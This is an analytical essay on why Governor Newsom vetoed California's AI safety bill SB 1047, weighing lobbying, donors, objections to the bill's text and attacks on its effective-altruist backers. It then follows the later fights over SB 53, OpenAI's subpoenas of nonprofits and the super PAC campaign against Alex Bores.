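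Trade associations came closest to using the cult label. Todd O'Boyle, quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, said legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms theoretical and cited research concluding that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". In these statements, both groups ridiculed or dismissed a fear rather than accusing particular people of belonging to a cult.

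A milder version of the same idea did reach Congress. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight Democrats told Newsom the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". The accelerationists may have influenced them, but the idea more likely came from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that Bender's testimony had contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. She gave that testimony in October 2023, before SB 1047 existed. The two congresswomen also wanted action on scams and fake pornography, which were low priorities for people who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

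A shared citation is one small sign of a link between Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Her letter of 7 August and the firm's letter to Wiener five days earlier both cite a Verge article about Meta withholding a model from Europe as evidence that companies might withhold models from California too. The story was well known, so this may be a coincidence. If the firm did supply the article, it passed on an argument about the economy, not a complaint about effective altruists.

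In these documents, nearly everyone who wrote to officials used arguments other than personal attacks, which suggests that they did not consider the attacks their strongest arguments. The documents do not record what people told Newsom in private.

### Newsom's allies

Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies, had supported both Newsom and Wiener. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Conway opposed SB 1047 and, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, reportedly lobbied hard to kill it. After the veto, he promised to work with Newsom on a regulatory framework. Garry Tan of Y Combinator thanked Newsom, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, praised his "leadership".

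Transformer also reports that a16z hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) reported that Kinney advised Newsom while companies paid his firm to influence Newsom's administration. So a16z could reach the governor without relying on posts on X.

Newsom himself gave this explanation some support. A few days before the veto, he said SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He also described standing backstage at a conference while two leaders in AI argued about whether he should sign. He may have been exaggerating, but these remarks suggest that he was undecided and that access to him mattered.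 The day before the veto, traders on prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 percent.

People who knew Californian politics mostly explained the veto in these terms. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed to the industry's effect on state income tax and the amount of organised local opposition. Cutler's explanation could be right even if no donor asked for a favour, because a governor with a large budget deficit has his own reasons to worry about an industry that pays so much of the state's tax.

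Newsom did not always veto bills that powerful technology groups opposed. He twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, but in 2024 he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, which O'Boyle's group and another technology association opposed. Transformer reports that Conway had stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic, which had come to lean towards it. Scott Alexander, who gives Conway much of the credit for the veto in Astral Codex Ten, admits that he does not fully understand why Conway cared.

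The label could still have influenced the outcome through these people. Tan, who had publicly mocked the bill's support from effective altruists, may have done the same in front of Newsom. The label could also have helped create the local opposition Cutler described. White and Korte report that criticism from tech workers "exploded on social media" and that founders grilled Wiener at a Y Combinator event in July. Some of these critics had presumably read that a rich sect was trying to stop AI research, but they had also read that the bill could put them in jail or end open-source AI. The threat of jail gives a founder more reason to attend a meeting than concern about who funds the bill's backers.

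Accounts differ on how much a16z's public campaign achieved. Fortune called it a "winning crusade". Alexander thought the firm drew most of the attention on Twitter, but that other opponents may have had more influence with politicians. If he is right, other opponents mattered more to Newsom than those who attacked the backers most loudly.

### Objections to the text and Newsom's stated reasons

The academics and members of Congress gave Newsom reasons he could repeat in public. Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that rules should address demonstrable risks. Newsom used the same phrase to describe the technology and wrote that any rule must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The phrase is common, and Newsom was more open than Lofgren to California acting alone. Even so, his message sounds much more like her letters than like anything Chau or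 Jeffries wrote.

Newsom also listened to the professors. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford interviewed him on stage earlier in 2024, and he named her to his expert group the day he vetoed the bill. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested in KQED's *California Blinks* that many people in Sacramento could not judge the bill's technical effects. With so many people in the industry calling it dangerous, he said, a veto may have seemed the safer choice. On this account, the number and standing of the critics mattered more than whether each was right.

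Newsom most visibly took up the economic argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that people often presented SB 1047 as a choice between innovation and regulation. Newsom used similar terms on stage that September, saying he wanted to keep California's "dominance". Neither framing depends on who had paid for the bill.

Newsom's own reasons are harder to accept in full. He objected that a law covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Alexander replied that the constituency for rejecting the bill on that ground was "zero", since opponents had wanted it to cover fewer models. He was right about the lobbying. But Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and many people shared that view, including Andrew Ng and, in a different form, Lofgren.

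Newsom's later conduct shows that he did not regard a threshold based on size as unacceptable in itself. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. He could reasonably answer that a threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are lighter. But that would mean the duties were a large part of his objection to SB 1047, and his veto message said little about them.

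Newsom's conduct before the veto also raises doubts. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill went through the legislature. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed the driverless truck bill and said he had offered several amendments to it. A governor who liked the aim of SB 1047 and disliked only parts of the text might have done the same for Wiener. Newsom may have thought no amendment could fix the bill, or he may have preferred not to commit himself until he knew who would be angry.

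White and Korte write that many people saw Pelosi's opposition as an effort to weaken Wiener, who might run against her daughter for the seat Pelosi held in Congress. Pelosi denied this on KQED, saying the bill "has nothing to do with elections". If the suspicion was correct, she opposed the bill because of Wiener's ambitions, not because of CAIS.

### The comparison with SB 53

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same sponsors except that Secure AI Project had replaced the CAIS Action Fund. This is roughly what one would expect if CAIS's reputation had caused SB 1047's defeat.

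Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 can't show whether the attacks helped defeat SB 1047, because too much else had changed. SB 53 was a weaker bill, with no shutdown requirement, yearly audit or general duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but had given SB 1047 only cautious support. Newsom's expert group had also delivered its report, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released in June, so he could say he had the evidence he had asked for.

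In 2024, Lofgren and OpenAI argued that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, and the Senate rejected the attempt 99–1, according to The New Republic. The argument that California should wait for federal rules had also become harder to make, because the main proposal in Washington was now to block state rules.

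The change of sponsor was also smaller than it looks. Encode had received some money from Jaan Tallinn's fund, and the Secure AI Project worked on the same kinds of risk as CAIS, so critics could call SB 53 a doomer bill if they wanted to.

The contents of SB 53 better fit the explanation that SB 1047 failed because of its text. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo named three parts of SB 1047 that they liked: CalCompute, the protection for whistleblowers and the public reporting that legislators had just added. SB 53 has all three. In CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), industry groups told Newsom that they would even support "something similar" the following year, perhaps building on federal safety standards. Such a promise is easy to make when asking for a veto, and in its 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI pressed him for nationally consistent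 rules instead. But Newsom did sign a bill made largely of the parts that critics in Congress had said they could accept.

### Evidence that could settle it

The participants who have spoken since the veto mostly blame the industry's power. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told White and Korte that supporters were "up against an industry that's not used to substantive regulations". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Transformer, which angrily criticized Newsom, blamed donors and false claims about the bill's contents. None of the three said that the smears worked. The losing side might prefer to blame money over its own reputation, but people who have been called extremists for months also have a motive to blame the smears.

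On this evidence, the label probably did little to cause the veto. Pressure from people Newsom knew, worry about the industry and respectable objections to the bill's text explain it well enough. It is much less clear which of the three mattered most, partly because they often came from the same people.

Newsom's aides could settle much of this question by describing the last weeks of September, as could the analyses that state agencies write for the governor on bills awaiting his signature. A memo warning that he would look like an ally of "doomers" would be strong evidence that the label mattered, while one about tax revenue or the cost of audits would suggest other reasons for the veto. Conway's messages and Kinney's talking points would show whether either man brought up effective altruism. Reporters could also ask the senators who did not vote in May and voted no in August, whom the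 roll calls name, why they did so.

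## Why some decisions drew scrutiny and others did not

Critics of SB 1047's backers repeatedly raised the same five things: Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS, FTX's gift, the creation of the Action Fund, Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, and the extinction statement. They seem to have paid much less attention to Open Philanthropy's exit grant, or to Economic Security California Action, although it and the Action Fund both sponsored the bill. Their attention did not match importance very well. Jaan Tallinn probably supplied most of the Action Fund's income in its first year and sat on CAIS's board, but in 2024 critics usually just listed him among the funders.

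### Politico's story about Washington

Part of the case against CAIS was published before Wiener introduced the full bill. In October 2023, Politico ran *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. The article also reported that CAIS, which organised the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

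Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it had grown largely because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. Ball gave much the same explanation for CAIS's influence in Sacramento the following summer.

The main critics Politico quoted were academics who wanted more regulation of existing AI. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought Congress should deal with problems like bias, and Raji feared that licensing advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 1047's opponents could repeat the criticism about billionaires' money and leave out the academics' demand for other rules. Andreessen had made a similar accusation four months before the Politico article, so the basic idea was already available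 to them.

Politico also had an email showing who was circulating a draft proposal and to whom. Nobody has produced that kind of evidence about SB 1047, and the bill's critics had to infer such details from lists of grants. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk that same month, but the email does not show that Open Philanthropy asked for the proposal. RAND confirmed the email, said the proposal was not yet final, and denied that funders influenced its recommendations.

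### Four possible explanations

Critics might have targeted a decision because it involved a published sum of money or a well-known person, fitted a familiar story, or helped the case against the bill. The ratings below are rough judgments about the summer of 2024.

| Decision | Published sum | Well-known person | Fitted a known story | Useful to opponents | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants | Yes | Moskovitz | Yes | Yes | High |
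| FTX's gift | Yes | Bankman-Fried | Yes | Yes | High |
| Creating the Action Fund | Little | Hendrycks | Yes | Yes | High |
| Gray Swan stake | No | Hendrycks | Partly | Yes | High |
| Extinction statement | No | Many signatories | Yes | Yes | High |
| Exit grant | Yes | Moskovitz | Yes | No | Low |
| Economic Security's role | No | Chris Hughes | No | Slightly | Low |
| Shared lobbying firm | Unclear | No | No | No | Low |
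| Tallinn's money for the Action Fund | Yes | Tallinn | Yes | Yes | Low |
| A state bill before a federal one | No | Wiener | Yes | Yes | High |

Dollar figures don't fully explain which decisions drew scrutiny. They make a charge easy to repeat, and Ball's "nearly $10m" was widely repeated. But critics also scrutinized Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, whose value nobody published, and the extinction statement, which involved no payment. They made little of the exit grant, even though its exact amount appeared on the same web page as the larger grants.

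In 2026 The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI safety groups, wrote that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's listed grants reach that total only if they include the exit grant, the payment with which it stopped funding CAIS. Without that grant, they come to about $10.6 million. The Dossier may have counted the exit grant without noticing what it was.

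Fame does not explain much of the difference either. Moskovitz and Chris Hughes both co-founded Facebook. Critics cast Moskovitz, whose money went to CAIS, as one of the villains, but they hardly mentioned Hughes, who helped start the network behind another of the bill's sponsors.

That difference is better explained by the story that people who followed technology already knew about effective altruism, Bankman-Fried and the fear of extinction. A grant from Moskovitz fitted that story, but a group that campaigned for guaranteed income and a public computing cluster did not. Opponents could have attacked Economic Security as a left-wing pressure group, but that would have done little to persuade a Democratic legislature, and it would have weakened the claim that believers in doom were behind the bill.

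Gray Swan is harder to explain this way, because the company had been secret and critics had no existing story about it to continue. It did fit Andreessen's older argument about Bootleggers who profit from regulation, but almost any financial interest would, so the argument does little to explain why critics chose this one.

Usefulness to an opponent explains most of the cases in the table, including the exit grant, which would have complicated the claim that Open Philanthropy was steering the bill. But this explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a fact was useful is that somebody used it, the explanation can never be wrong. A fair test needs a plainly useful fact that critics did not use.

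Tallinn's fund had made an award to the lobbying arm itself. Chau named him as a funder of the movement, yet the award and the board seat seem to have played almost no part in the criticism. All four explanations predict that critics would have used both in their attacks. Perhaps they didn't look. The figures for Open Philanthropy and FTX had already appeared in the press, while finding Tallinn's meant reading through the results of a grant round.

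Ball, Lofgren and OpenAI all objected to starting with a state, arguing that California should not make rules for the whole country. But they treated this as a question of policy, and few people asked what the sponsors gained from working in Sacramento. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, gave one answer in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that in California, outside groups that cosponsor a bill "can be in the room" when legislators settle its details. Encode, she said, had been present for many of those negotiations on SB 1047 and SB 53, though Wiener steered them. That remark could have helped Gorrell's argument in 2024. The Action Fund had also registered to lobby in Washington, so it had not given up on Congress.

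The shared lobbying firm is the least certain case. A forum commenter said that several lobbyists from one firm, which the commenter did not name, had represented both OpenAI and the Action Fund in 2024. The commenter mentioned the overlap to dispute the picture of corporate lobbyists facing scrappy charities, and did not allege a conflict of interest. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Schumer aide on Akin team lobbying for OpenAI*, OpenAI hired the large firm Akin Gump in late 2023, but this does not show that the Action Fund used it too.

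If the comment is right, the firm took money from both sides, which would have undermined how each side described the fight. Opponents presented CAIS as the industry's enemy, and the bill's backers presented themselves as outspent by the industry.

A shared firm did make the news two years later, when the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project had hired the same firm in Nebraska within days of each other. The article treated this as a sign of how entangled they were. The two groups were allies who openly worked on the same bills, so the overlap was much less surprising than one between OpenAI and the Action Fund would have been, but it supported a story about a coordinated campaign.

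### OpenAI's subpoenas

The charge about hidden donors outlasted SB 1047, and in 2025 OpenAI pursued it through subpoenas. Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI suggested that he was connected to nonprofits that had criticised the plan. At least seven of these nonprofits had received subpoenas by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

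OpenAI's demands covered much more than Musk. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the company asked The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and an income of less than $75,000 the year before, for all its funding sources and the date and size of each donation. OpenAI also asked Encode for documents about SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to produce its papers on SB 1047 almost a year after the veto.

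Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. He said the nonprofits' shared opposition "raised transparency questions about who was funding them", Zeff reported. The shared opposition was a reason to ask about Musk, but weak evidence of a link to him. *OpenAI #15*, a post on LessWrong, argued that AI safety groups had their own reasons to oppose the restructuring, because they thought it would weaken the nonprofit's control of the company. Kwon's reason also does not explain why OpenAI needed to know how anyone had lobbied for a state law.

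OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI suspected that one group was connected to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly owners said they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

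The fund of Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had publicly recommended a small grant to Encode in 2024. This answered O'Leary's question, but OpenAI does not seem to have raised it publicly.

On 29 August 2025, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it, according to Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). Musk's case ended on 18 May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not address OpenAI's suspicions about the nonprofits, which had denied any ties to Musk.

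The subpoenas caused problems even for groups that did not hand everything over. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Field that insurers had refused to cover him, at least one of them because of the dispute. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but Revanur said its staff had worried that their conversations with legislators might leak. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

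Nathan Calvin, one of the people OpenAI subpoenaed, had been one of SB 1047's main public defenders in 2024, but critics then concentrated on Hendrycks. Calvin moved from the Action Fund to Encode, according to the Berkman Klein Center's speaker biography, *Nathan Calvin*. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy served him the subpoena in person while he was having dinner.

Revanur said relations between OpenAI and Encode have since improved. By her 2026 interview, OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill requiring outside audits, the kind of provision that legislators had dropped from SB 53. She credited pressure from OpenAI's employees and from outside groups, and did not claim that Encode alone had changed the company's mind.

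### Sacks, Bores and the red states

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", Zeff reported, meaning that it was spreading fear to obtain laws that would burden smaller rivals. Midha had made a similar charge about SB 1047. The charge fitted Anthropic somewhat better in 2025, because it had endorsed SB 53, but Zeff noted that a cunning company was unlikely to make an enemy of the federal government. Sacks disliked state AI safety laws, but his accusation did not stop New York from enacting one that December or Illinois from following in 2026. By October 2026, executives from six technology companies had also signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump that promised independent auditors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*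 (2026).

The campaign against Alex Bores was the most expensive attack on a single person. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the chief sponsor of the state's safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. In November 2025 he became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising). Bellan (2025) reported in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* that the group's heads accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation". Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave the group a combined $50 million, according to Reuters, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

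The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, for donations from its employees and for support from rival super PACs, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. They had little to do with extinction or effective altruism, and they gave voters no way to judge whether the RAISE Act was a good law. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own backers, co-founded Palantir. The group had evidently chosen a charge that would bother Democratic voters, whether or not it bothered its donors.

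Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, 39 percent to 35 with most votes counted. It is hard to say how much Leading the Future contributed to his loss. The group spent more than $8 million, but super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million on Bores's side, and Lasher had at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chances at 10 percent when the group entered the race and at 31 percent the day before the vote. Some observers thought the attacks had made him better known. Even so, Leading the Future was active in at least 48 congressional races by October.

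The Washington Examiner, writing for a different audience, linked AI safety groups to the Left. Early in 2026, its *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* described how Encode and the Secure AI Project supported a safety bill in Utah. It reported that Encode had received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of Pierre Omidyar's network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation in 2024, and had given $10,000 to the bill's Republican author shortly before he introduced it. The Examiner's second article, in April, made similar points about Nebraska and Tennessee.

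Neither article mentions effective altruism. A gift from a Democratic donor would have embarrassed nobody in California's legislature in 2024, but Republican legislators in Utah might well care about it. Some of the Examiner's facts were useful to those legislators, above all the campaign donation. Others, such as the pronouns that Encode's staff listed on LinkedIn, were very weak evidence of anything. Because the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, the Examiner's case against it relied mainly on people who had once worked for Open Philanthropy.

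The two groups replied that they worked with both parties, and the Secure AI Project cited polling showing 91 percent support for the Utah bill among Republicans and Democrats alike. Encode later listed laws in Illinois, New York and California among its recent wins, but none in Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee. The White House had called Utah's bill "unfixable", and that probably mattered more to Republicans than an article about donors.

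### Which charges lasted

Attacks over funding lasted longest. The Dossier brought up Moskovitz's grants to CAIS again when it attacked Humans First, a campaign group whose founders had worked at CAIS. Tallinn received more attention only in 2026, when The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published its investigation *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The newspaper linked Encode to effective altruism through two of the funders that Encode names publicly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It said Tallinn founded and leads both, although Max Tegmark is the institute's president.

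The question of who writes the bills came up again when the newsletter writer Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, accused the campaign group ControlAI of drafting bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. He later corrected the headline's claim, because ControlAI had written the British bill but only consulted on the American one. Gorrell's phrase "in all but name" blurred the same distinction between helping with a bill and writing it.

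Accusing people of believing in extinction risk became less effective. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, an October 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, cited polling in which 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Critics would struggle to portray such a common view as the belief of a small sect. But the same pollster found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, so voters did not yet treat it as a priority. Critics seem to have stopped mentioning Gray Swan, presumably because Hendrycks no longer owned any of it.

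Encode's *Donate* says the group has a "strict policy" against taking money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies, although it accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. The page has no date, so the policy may be older than the subpoenas. It would address a suspicion that OpenAI's rivals were paying Encode directly, but it does not exclude investors in those companies, and Tallinn's fund is on Encode's published list of supporters. The Stanford Review used that list in its criticism of Encode. The Secure AI Project published no such list, so the Examiner relied on the previous jobs of the project's staff. Both groups drew criticism, but Encode's list lets readers check claims about its funding.

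### What hostile critics find

A defender of the attacks could argue that hostile critics find things friendly ones miss. The best example is Gray Swan, a company that tested AI models and was partly owned by Hendrycks, the director of a group sponsoring the bill. His allies had more opportunity than anyone to question whether he should own a stake, but critics on X raised the issue publicly, and he soon gave up his shares. Opponents have more reason to publish an embarrassing fact than allies, who could be hurt by it.

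The same incentive works against the industry. Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, helped investigate Build American AI, the sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future. A reporter sympathetic to the industry might never have done so. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, he and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", which posed as opposite sides of the debate. "John Doomer" posted violent language of the kind that people linked to the super PAC had blamed for attacks on Sam Altman's property.

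SB 1047's critics were hostile, but that did not make them thorough. They found Hendrycks's link to Gray Swan, which was on the company's own website, but nobody found the much stronger evidence about Tallinn. Hostile critics also choose what to publish partly by how much it will hurt, which is a poor measure of how bad a decision was. FTX's gift became one of CAIS's worst liabilities, even though many other charities would have accepted the money in 2022 and Hendrycks's silence at the hearing was a much clearer mistake.

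Friendly critics sometimes provide scrutiny too. Transformer, which had defended SB 1047 and condemned the veto, published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* during the 2026 campaign. It reported that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, had given super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Michael Cohen, the largest publicly named individual donor, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".
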